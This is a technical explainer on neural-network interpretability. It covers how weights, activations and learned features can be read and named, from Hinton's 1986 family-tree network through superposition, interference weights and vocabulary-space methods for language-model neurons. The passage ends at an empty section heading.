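# Reading the weights of deep networks and naming the features they learn

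## What do the weights, activations and codes of a deep network hold?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. The input might be a photograph or a sentence, and the output might be a category or a guess at the next word. People choose the number of layers and how they connect. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the layers, often billions of them, until the network gives the right outputs on a large set of examples. Nobody writes those numbers by hand, and they have no comments or names.

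Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a deep network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces part of the field's history to 1986. That year, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on the relatives in two invented families and found that some of its units tracked recognisable facts about the people. The network is small enough to describe completely, and most of the terms used to describe it also apply to large networks.

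### One layer by hand

A layer takes in a list of numbers, x, and gives out another list, h:

h = f(Wx + b)

Each number in h is the value of one unit. The unit multiplies each input by its *weight* for that input, adds up the products, adds its *bias*, and passes the total through a fixed function f. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A bias is a learned number that shifts the point at which the unit responds. W is the table of weights, with one row per unit, and b is the list of biases.

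This example has two inputs and two units. Unit 1 has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, and unit 2 has weights 1 and 1 and bias −2. The function f is the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Input x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2·3 − 1·1 − 1 = 4 | 1·3 + 1·1 − 2 = 2 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 2·1 − 1·2 − 1 = −1, so 0 | 1·1 + 1·2 − 2 = 1 | (0, 1) |

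Unit 2 is a crude adder that outputs zero until its inputs sum to more than 2, which is its bias with the sign flipped. In a deep network, h becomes the x of the next layer. Without the bend in f, two layers in a row would be equivalent to one multiplication by one table.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described the training procedure that underlies most networks today. It starts from small random weights, runs the examples through, and measures the error E, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the actual outputs and the desired ones. Working back from the last layer, it computes how E would change if each weight changed slightly. Then it moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers E:

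Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step. Biases move in the same way, since a bias is only a weight on an extra input whose value is always 1. The number of layers and units, the wiring, the function f and what the input and output units stand for all stay as the designer left them.

*Hidden* units sit between the inputs and the outputs, and the task specifies no desired state for them. Training shapes them only through their effect on the error at the outputs. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), a longer chapter by the same three authors, points out that a network without hidden units has no internal representation and can use only the coding that the outside world provides.

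Sometimes a person can read a network's solution directly from its weights. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with two hidden units to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs was symmetrical about its middle. In each hidden unit, the weights on mirrored inputs had the same size and opposite signs, so the weighted inputs of a symmetrical row summed to zero. The sizes were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so no other row could cancel. Negative biases kept both hidden units off for symmetrical rows, and the output unit's positive bias then turned it on.

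### Two families in one network

The family network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relationships, from "father" to "niece", connect the people, and together the trees contain 104 instances of a person, a relationship and whoever stands in that relationship to them. The network receives the person and the relationship and has to switch on the right output units. For Colin and "aunt", there are two right answers, Margaret and Jennifer.

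The bottom layer has 24 input units, one per person, and 12 more, one per relationship. Each group feeds its own group of six hidden units. Both groups of six feed a central layer of 12, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one per person. To present Colin, one sets his input unit to 1 and the other 23 person units to 0. This input carries no information about age, nationality or parentage, and the inputs for any two people differ by the same amount. Hinton chose this encoding so that the network could learn to treat Colin and his sister Charlotte as similar only from the facts about them.

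The network therefore has to represent each person with six units, and the values of those units are that person's code. The code is a *distributed representation*, in which many units together represent each person and each unit helps represent many people.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 instances, going through them 1,500 times. By then every correct output unit was above 0.8 and every other one was below 0.2. He did this twice, starting from different random weights, and tested each network on the four instances he had held back. One got all four right and the other got three. Four instances make a small test, but a network that had only learned which inputs tend to go with which outputs would have done badly on it, because the held-back answers had never occurred with those people during training. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics*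 (2022), Hinton said the most exciting part was the feature vectors that the network learned.

### Weights, activations and code space

After training, the weights are the same whether the question concerns Colin or Sophia, but the *activations* depend on the input. An activation is the value of a unit, or the vector of values of a whole layer, on one particular input. Colin produces one set of six values in the people group, and Sophia produces another. With these six values as coordinates, each person is a point in a space with six axes, the *code space* of that layer. In the worked example above, the code space was a plane, and the two inputs were at (4, 2) and (0, 1). A layer of a language model may have thousands of axes, too many to picture, but distances and directions still work as they do in the plane.

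Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. A weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so nobody can tell what the weight means without knowing what both activations mean. People who reverse-engineer ordinary software have a similar problem, since the compiled file has usually lost its variable names. But somebody once wrote that software in a readable language, whereas with a trained network, according to the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, "there was never anything like source code in the middle".

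The weights do have one advantage over the activations. They determine what the network will do on every possible input, whereas activations show only what it does on inputs that someone has run.

### What the six units tracked

In Hinton's first layer, the weights and the codes are nearly the same. Only one person's input unit is on at a time, so the six weights leading out of Colin's unit are Colin's code, apart from any bias and the squashing by f. Hinton could therefore show everybody's code at once by drawing the weights. His diagram has a block of 24 rectangles for each of the six units. White rectangles are positive weights, black ones are negative, and the area of each shows the weight's size. The English people are in the top row of each block, with their Italian counterparts directly underneath.

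Unit 1 mainly encoded nationality. Most of the other units did not, so an English person's code closely resembled that of their Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family tree tended to carry over to the other. Unit 2 encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate value, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. No unit encoded the person's sex. Hinton guessed that this was unnecessary because the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, as an aunt is always a woman. One of the six relationship units was used entirely to predict the sex of the answer. Hinton did not interpret units 3, 4 and 5.

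To make the weights easier to inspect, he also shrank each one by 0.2 per cent after every update, so that a weight stayed large only if it kept reducing the error. But this *weight decay* sometimes split one unit's function between two units with weights half the size, because it favours a smaller sum of squared weights. The squares of two weights of w/2 add up to w²/2, while the square of a single weight of w is w².

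Nationality, generation and branch are *features*, properties of the input or of the computation that the network represents. Here each one lay mainly along a single unit, which is one axis of the code space, but a feature can also lie along a direction that involves many units. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes a feature's vector, which gives the direction and strength with which a layer encodes it, from its activation, a single number that measures to what extent the feature is present in a given input. A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions by encoding them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

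Researchers do not agree on what "feature" means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word is used for single neurons, directions and the nodes of a circuit. Olah tries several definitions and is satisfied with none. Defining a feature as any property people can put into words excludes properties they have no words for, while defining it as any function of the input admits an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with it. Hinton's diagrams do not quite meet this condition, because they show what unit 2 responds to but not what happens to the answers if it is held fixed. Still, information about the person can reach the answer only through the six units, and weight decay had removed most of the idle weights.

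A *label* is the word, phrase or sentence that somebody attaches to a feature. "Generation" is a label. It has no place in training, because the error depends on the outputs, and the outputs depend on the inputs, the weights and the biases. No name for unit 2 occurs anywhere in that chain, so no derivative can improve it, and renaming the unit leaves every output as it was. (Machine learning also uses "label" for the desired output in a training example. Those labels fix what the output units stand for and give the hidden units no names.)

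Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active, instead of saying that activity in the unit means the person is old. The unit divides the people into two groups. The network learned this division, but Hinton supplied the word "old", and listing the people avoids awkward questions about whether the network really understands what the word means. A good set of units divides the people in ways that help to express the regularities of the domain.

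Hinton was in an unusually good position to name the features because he had designed the family trees and knew everyone's nationality, generation and branch before he looked at the weights. He also arranged the diagram so that counterparts lined up. With the same people in random order, the same weights would have looked like noise until someone thought to sort them. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020), which retells the experiment, notes that Hinton constructed both the trees and the input codes, and that the codes contained no features for age, gender or nationality. The network therefore learned its features from regularities in the facts.

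### Autoencoders and transformers

Unlike the family network, an *autoencoder* does not need anyone to provide the right answers, because its target is its own input. An encoder computes a code, h = f(Wx + b), a decoder computes a reconstruction from it, x̂ = W′h + b′, and training reduces the squared difference between x̂ and x. If the code has fewer units than the input, the network cannot copy everything, so it does best by exploiting regularities in the data. A sparse autoencoder usually has a larger code and keeps most of its entries at zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also use an encoder and a decoder to define how well a layer holds a feature. The decoder estimates the feature's value from the activations, and scores 1 if it is always right and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average.

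A *transformer* is the design behind current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each position in the text. Each layer updates these vectors in two steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h)
h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step moves information between positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, and its standard form is W₂ f(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, the layer from the worked example with a second table of weights after it. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Each step adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier steps have added. This shared running total is called the *residual stream*. Barez and colleagues credit this view to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda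 and colleagues, 2021). The view is convenient for analysis because one can ask what each component contributed to the sum.

Some newer models use several parallel streams instead of one. In DeepSeek's V4 language models, learned matrices mix these streams at every layer (DeepSeek technical report, 2026). *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to such models.

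The larger of the two V4 models has 1.6 trillion parameters, counting both weights and biases. Hinton's network has 576 weights if each unit connects to every unit in the layer it feeds. DeepSeek trained its model on 33 trillion tokens. Nobody built that data from a known set of facts, as Hinton's was built from family trees, so there is no list of properties to compare with the units. Can anyone still read the weights, as Hinton read his? What structure can people find in the weights and codes without using labels? If they find some, what justifies naming it?

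## Why can the weights and biases not be read directly?

Reading a network directly would mean picking one number from the file, such as the weight from unit 212 to unit 9, and stating what it is for. Hinton came close to this with his six units. It fails with most networks because a single weight or bias usually has no fixed meaning of its own, so a better diagram would not help. There are several separate reasons for this, some of which apply even to networks with two units.

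### Different weights, same function

In the worked example above, unit 1 has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1. Multiplying all three by 10 raises the unit's output on (3, 1) from 4 to 40. Dividing every weight leading out of unit 1 by 10 then cancels the change for every input, because the rectifier satisfies f(az) = a·f(z) for any positive a. The bias could therefore have been −10 or −0.001 without changing the network's output, provided the unit's other weights were rescaled to match.

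The two units can also trade places. Swap the two rows of W, the two biases and the weights that lead out of the units, and again nothing changes at the output. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a *parameter space symmetry* as a map φ from one setting θ of the weights and biases to another such that

f_θ(x) = f_φ(θ)(x) for all inputs x and all settings θ.

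Reordering is a symmetry for any function f that acts on each unit separately. Scaling is a symmetry only for functions like the rectifier. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that it fails for tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it leaves a tanh network's output unchanged. A tanh layer of 10 units therefore has 10! = 3,628,800 orders and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 choices of sign, or 3,715,891,200 equivalent settings. A rectifier layer of 10 units has the same number of orders, but each unit can also be rescaled freely, so it has infinitely many equivalent settings.

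Hinton's family network has hidden units in groups of 6, 6, 12 and 6. Reordering the units within each group gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ networks that produce the same output for every input, but "unit 1 encodes nationality" is true of only some of them.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in networks' parameters to symmetries like these. They complicate reading the weights more than they prevent it. Scaling a rectifier unit changes neither the ratios among its incoming weights and bias nor the product of any incoming weight and any outgoing one. An analyst can also remove the freedom to rescale by convention, for example by scaling every unit until its vector of incoming weights has length 1. However, the symmetries do rule out comparing two networks weight by weight, at least until someone has matched up their units.

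The freedom is much greater where no function f acts on the separate coordinates. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the example of word embeddings, the vectors with which a language model represents its input words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that read the embeddings by M⁻¹, changes all the coordinates but leaves the model the same. Apart from layer normalisation, the residual stream of a transformer has this freedom too, so the individual entries of the matrices that write to the stream and read from it are arbitrary, and only the products of these matrices are fixed. Elhage and colleagues call a basis *privileged* if something in the architecture, such as an activation function, makes its axes special. Features have some reason to line up with single units in a privileged basis, but they may still not do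 so.

### A later weight depends on both of its ends

In the first layer of a vision network, each weight corresponds to a pixel, so arranging a unit's weights in the positions of their pixels gives a small picture of the pattern that activates the unit. Weights in the second layer correspond to the outputs of first-layer units instead of pixels, so they can't be turned into a picture this way.

Unit 2 of the worked example has weights 1 and 1 and bias −2. It responds to a bright pair if its inputs are the brightnesses of two pixels, but the same three numbers make a crude car detector if its inputs are the outputs of a wheel detector and a window detector. The bias sets a threshold in the units of the earlier detectors' outputs, and the scaling symmetry makes those units arbitrary.

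One might hope to get back to the pixels by multiplying the layers together. That would work if the layers were linear, but with rectifiers the product depends on the input. Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights 1 and −1 on units 1 and 2. On the input (3, 1) both units are on, so the effective weights of the two inputs on this later unit are

1·(2, −1) − 1·(1, 1) = (1, −2).

On the input (1, 2), unit 1 is off and contributes nothing, leaving −(1, 1) = (−1, −1). A small rise in the first input therefore lowers the later unit here but raises it in the other case. Ten rectifier units can have up to 1,024 patterns of on and off, each with its own picture.

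An analyst therefore has to work inwards from the inputs and outputs, whose meanings are known. The symmetry detector of Rumelhart and colleagues was readable because its two hidden units connected directly to both the inputs and the output. In Hinton's network, the central layer of 12 units connects directly to neither, and all the units named above are next to the inputs.

### One fact, many weights

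Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, used a very small network to argue that a network may contain nothing that corresponds to a single fact. They started from the way people ordinarily talk about beliefs. Someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. A detective can infer from what he knows about the train that the butler is lying, without using what he knows about the hotel. This way of talking treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and can act one at a time, which the paper calls *propositional modularity*. Older computer models of memory had this property. In a semantic network, for instance, each proposition has its own node, and deleting the node leaves the rest of the memory unchanged.

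Ramsey, Stich and Garon's Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases in total. Each input was a sentence coded as 16 binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it has. "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. They trained Network B the same way on those 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

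If a network stored each fact in a particular place, removing the sentence about eggs from network B should mean removing some part of B. Ramsey and colleagues found differences between the two networks throughout the weights and biases, but could not identify any of them with the added sentence. Each sentence depends on many weights, which also help with many other sentences. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a causal role in a particular answer. They argued more broadly that if human memory works like this, nothing in it corresponds to beliefs as people ordinarily conceive of them.

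They considered several replies:

- A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, yet an engineer who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. Perhaps the network has a hidden code of this kind. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critic to make it likely.
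- Perhaps the code is in the activations. "Dogs have fur" produces the values (21, 75, 73, 12) in Network A's hidden units, a point in code space that belongs to that sentence alone. They answered that the network has this activation pattern only while it is processing the sentence, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else.
- Perhaps the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. But the dispositions for different sentences all rest on the same weights, so one cannot be at work while another is idle.

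In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Frances Egan objects to inferring from how networks work that there are no beliefs. She points out that quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday notion of a table, but this does not imply that there are no tables.

For someone trying to read weights, the comparison of networks A and B matters more than the argument about beliefs, but it is weaker than it looks. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually have different weights throughout, even if they learn the same 16 sentences. Training may put the units in a different order or reach a different solution. Unless both runs began from the same weights, subtracting A's weights from B's would not isolate the sentence about eggs, even if that sentence were stored in a separate place.

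The input codes raise another doubt. The codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs, which the training sentences give to dogs or cats, all contain at least four 1s. Those for scales, fins and gills, which the sentences give to fish, contain exactly two. A rule that combines whether the animal is a fish with the number of 1s in the property's code gets all 16 sentences right without storing any of them. It would also explain how the network generalised to two sentences outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues do not report looking for such a rule. If Network A did learn something like it, the weights have no separate place for each sentence because the rule works without one, and the things to look for are features, as in Hinton's network.

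### Five features in two dimensions

Features may also be hard to find. In the vision models that Elhage and colleagues had studied, some neurons matched clean features, such as a curve at a certain angle, but this seemed rare in large language models. Many neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation, since features that outnumber a layer's dimensions cannot each have their own neuron.

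Elhage and colleagues built a model small enough to show this happening. It is an autoencoder with a list of feature values x as its input and a shorter code h:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction in which h represents one feature. The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product of directions i and j, which measures how strongly feature j leaks into the reading for feature i. With five features, two dimensions, and each feature absent 90 per cent of the time, training arranged the five directions as a pentagon.

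The arithmetic fits on a few lines. In a regular pentagon neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart, with cosines 0.309 and −0.809. Let every direction have squared length r² and every reading have the same bias b. When one feature is fully active, its own reading should be 1 and its neighbours' readings should be 0:

r² + b = 1
0.309r² + b = 0

The solution is r² = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The leak into each neighbour is 0.309 × 1.447 = 0.447, which the bias cancels exactly. The leak into the other two features is negative, so the rectifier removes it. Five features therefore fit into two dimensions, and any one of them can be recovered exactly when it is fully active and the other four are inactive.

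| Features active | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 alone, at strength 0.618 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbours are active together, both readings are too high. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both of their readings are zero, and feature 2, which is absent, gets a reading of 0.447. The sum of directions 1 and 3 equals 0.618 times direction 2, so the last two cases in the table put h at the same point, and no readout of h can tell them apart.

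The bias of −0.447 is a noise threshold. Its value follows from the angles between the directions, and it would be the same whether the five features were dog breeds or verb tenses. The drawback is that any feature weaker than 0.309 reads as zero, and a strength of 0.5 reads as 0.28. A bias can also hold a fact about the data, though a very small one. When the toy model leaves out a feature altogether, training sets that feature's bias to the feature's average value, which serves as a constant guess.

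According to Elhage and colleagues, training settles on an arrangement that makes such errors when the benefit of representing another feature outweighs the interference it causes. In a model without the rectifier, the benefit of an extra feature beyond the number of dimensions never outweighs its interference. With the rectifier, negative interference causes no error as long as only one feature is active, and a negative bias removes small positive interference too. Errors arise when features are active together. If each of the five features is active 10 per cent of the time, independently, two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, the figure is about 0.1 per cent. Accordingly, the model kept only the two most important features when features were dense, but kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions, when features were absent 80 per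 cent of the time.

A space with m dimensions has only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m, so larger layers have room for far more of them than a plane does. Some overlap is still unavoidable when there are more than m directions. Shi and colleagues show that for d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, counting each pair twice, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. For five directions in a plane, this lower bound is 7.5, and the regular pentagon attains it.

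Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic unit does not by itself prove superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features at right angles, one on each unit's axis, and turn both by 45°. Both units now respond to both features, yet the directions do not overlap, and turning them back restores the original code. The toy features are also independent of each other, while real ones often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that much of the interference reinforces the signal, and a rectifier with a negative bias suppresses the harmful remainder.

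### Weights between features

Even if someone had found and correctly named every feature in two consecutive layers, it would still be hard to say which features act on which, because superposition affects the weights between features as well as the features themselves.

In the pentagon example, W has 10 numbers and WᵀW has 25, one for each pair of features. These 25 numbers are *virtual weights*, the direct effects of one interpretable component on another, calculated by multiplying the matrices between them. Five of them pass each feature to its own reading, as intended, and equal 1.447. Ten others equal 0.447, and the remaining ten equal −1.171. The last ten are nearly as large in magnitude as the five useful ones, so someone who read them literally would report that feature 1 strongly suppresses features 3 and 4, even though the features are unrelated in the data.

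Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call connections like these *interference weights*. They offer two definitions and ask readers to treat their results as preliminary. The first definition compares each virtual weight with its counterpart in an imagined larger network that has room for every feature. The second measures how removing the virtual weight changes the loss (the error that training reduces). When Olah and colleagues trained two toy models from different random starts, only the useful weights agreed between the models. That suggests a way to separate useful weights from interference, but it is not clear that interference in language models is equally random. Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Signal in the Noise*, built interventions from interference patterns that two small models shared, and these shifted the behaviour of much larger models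 in predictable ways.

In a more elaborate toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, Olah and colleagues found that useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not have removed only the interference. They think interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a network as a whole, as opposed to explaining its behaviour on one input at a time.

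### A weight that only does harm

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on real text. The model is deliberately simple, with one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, 2.9 million parameters, and no biases or layer normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network with 4,096 features trained to predict the MLP's output from its input, and added a term to correct for the transcoder's errors.

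They then multiplied out the matrices between everything that has an interpretation: input tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and *logits*, the model's scores for each possible next token. Three families of virtual weights run directly from tokens and positions to logits, from tokens and positions to features, and from features to logits. Three more involve attention. Together they contain about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of parameters. The direct path from tokens to logits shows why there are so many. About two million learned numbers in the input and output tables produce a separate weight for each of the 16.8 million pairs of input token and next token, and all of those weights pass through 256 dimensions.

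The study opens with the example of the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model correctly completes with "E" after the token "IN". However, the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit is the one for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training set.

Two measures show what this weight does. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities change when one removes the weight. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of token j, to which the model gives probability p_j, it is

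½ w² E[s² p_j(1 − p_j)],

where E is the average over the text. A large w can have almost no effect, because p_j may be close to zero whenever the source is active. That is the case for "utions": other paths push its score down, and the weight's effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

*Helpfulness* is the average change in the loss when one removes the weight. A positive value means that the model does worse without it. For weights that lead to a logit, the change at each position in the text is

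ln(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw·[j is the actual next token],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight that is in use, the first term is negative, since removing the weight takes probability away from token j and leaves more for the others. Only the second term can make the weight worth having, and after "IN" the next token is never "utions". This weight can therefore only do harm. The demonstration is unusually clean because both of its ends are tokens, so nobody can blame a badly chosen feature.

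Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gives a far more sensible list, made up of upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. For some other components, size alone works well. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights favour Arabic script.

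A list of the largest positive weights into a feature can miss how the feature works. For example, one feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The line-break token itself has only a weak positive weight, and the weights that matter are the negative ones from other whitespace tokens. In code, attention raises the feature's activation on line breaks and other whitespace alike, and the negative weights suppress it on everything but line breaks.

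To find how many virtual weights a reader could discard, Turner and colleagues then removed them in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that the model had not trained on. The loss is in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. Assigning equal probability to all 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats per token, and the trained model's loss was 3.38.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
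|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Among less effective weights, helpful and harmful ones were mixed, so effectiveness could not separate them.

This is encouraging, but the number of weights that remain is still very large. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent helped on average, 12.7 per cent did nothing, and about 40 per cent did harm on average. Many weights can still be removed with little loss because most of the helpful ones help by a minute amount. Just 2.43 per cent of the weights would preserve 90 per cent of the total helpfulness in the sample, but preserving 99 per cent would take 13.6 per cent. Even 2 per cent of the 331 million virtual weights is over six million, about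 twice as many parameters as the original model had. When Turner and colleagues cut the expansion to 1 per cent, roughly the size of the original model, its performance suffered badly.

These tools also require a lot of computation. Reliably estimating how much a single virtual weight helps takes a great deal of text, because the same weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. There is also a virtual weight for each pair of features, so a model with millions of features would have trillions of them.

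Turner and colleagues do not expect a sharper measure of importance to solve the problem, because nearly half the weights are of some use. They blame the basis, the set of components between which they calculated the weights. Some of the transcoder's features are polysemantic, and the attention heads probably are too. Tokens may also be the wrong units for many rules. If 1,000 tokens that end words all make 1,000 tokens that begin words more likely, describing this between individual tokens takes a million weights, but describing it between the two groups takes one. They suggest that in a better basis, one could discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful and read the few that remain. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such a basis by splitting the weights themselves into simple parts, and weight-sparse training is meant to avoid the problem by keeping most weights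 at zero from the start.

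## What do the weights show when they are taken apart?

If we know what the two units connected by a weight do, we can usually tell what the weight is for. Interpretability researchers showed this in detail with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It has curve detectors, each tuned to a different orientation. InceptionV1 applies the same units at every position in an image, so the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. A later curve detector has positive weights on earlier detectors with a similar orientation, placed along the path of the curve, and negative weights on those with the opposite orientation.

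A pattern like this could still be an interpretation that someone has imposed on a convenient picture. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) therefore set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, without any training, using the rules they had read from the learned weights. The artificial detectors responded to curves much as the learned ones did.

The method needs units that people already understand, and InceptionV1 does not have enough of them. A few layers later, the network has a clean car detector, but several of the detector's strongest connections are to units that mainly detect dogs, so a picture of those weights makes sense only at the car detector's end.

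### Neuron weights as lists of words

In a language model, some weights can be interpreted by their effect on known outputs, the tokens in the vocabulary. When a neuron in an MLP is active, it adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream. Multiplying w by U, the matrix that converts the residual stream into scores for the next token, gives one number per token. The tokens with the highest numbers are the ones the neuron promotes, provided later layers don't change its contribution. For a polysemantic neuron, however, the list mixes unrelated tokens.

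Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the concepts mixed together in a neuron's weights with a method called ROTATE. It relies on *kurtosis*, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of a vector's token scores is 98 if the vector raises one token in 100 by a fixed amount and leaves the others unchanged, but only 1 if it raises half of them by that amount. Earlier work had found neurons in two language models that each promote a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95 per cent in the other.

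ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector w and turns it into a nearby vector v whose token scores are more sharply peaked, by minimising

−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises v for moving away from w. Once the search settles, the method masks the tokens that stand out most in v and starts again, so that it doesn't keep finding the same direction. Over fifty rounds, it finds up to fifty directions, called *vocabulary channels*, for each weight vector, without running the model.

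Avrahamy and colleagues tested the channels of 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model described each channel, then wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the matching texts. In Llama, 71 per cent of channels passed in one layer and 58 per cent in the other. In Gemma, 46 and 47 per cent passed. The random baseline was 17 to 25 per cent. The main alternative explains a neuron's weights using the sparse autoencoder latents whose encoder directions best match those weights. These latents passed 33 to 49 per cent of the time.

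The causal results are stronger. Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel from a neuron's output vector and had the model put the remaining vector into words. The removed channel's tokens then appeared 87 to 90 per cent less often. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens slightly more common.

Even so, more than half of the Gemma channels failed the first test. ROTATE also works best in middle and late layers, where the weights align with the vocabulary, and it cannot find a direction that corresponds to no particular set of words. It finds the channels without data, but their descriptions came partly from texts that activate them.

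### Networks built to be read

Another option is to change the network so that its weights are easier to interpret. The MLP in many current language models multiplies two sets of weighted sums together, after passing one of them through a bent function σ:

W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Dropping σ gives a *bilinear* layer. Its output in any chosen direction is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which one can rewrite as

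λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each v is a pattern that stays the same for every input, unlike the effective weights of a rectifier network. The sign of its λ determines whether the pattern raises or lowers the output. For example, if a unit multiplies x₁ + x₂ by x₁ − x₂, the product is x₁² − x₂², so the first input raises the output and the second lowers it. Neither factor shows this on its own. Avrahamy and colleagues note that Pearce and colleagues (2025) found such patterns to be often interpretable.

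However, the network has to be trained this way from the start, and the analyst has to choose an output direction whose meaning is known. The patterns for that direction are all at right angles to each other, so there can be no more of them than the layer has dimensions. They therefore cannot match a larger set of overlapping features one for one.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that keep nearly all their weights at exactly zero throughout training. Each unit connects to only a few others, so a person can trace the connections. For a narrow task, such as closing a string in code with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues deleted everything the task did not need and were left with circuits small enough to follow by hand. Training these models takes far more computation than training ordinary ones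 of the same ability. Jacob Drori has also objected that the small circuits can be unfaithful, meaning they can get the right answer without computing it the way the whole network does. Researchers often delete parts until a task only just works, and researchers using parameter decomposition have since measured an example of this problem.

### Splitting weights into parts that add up

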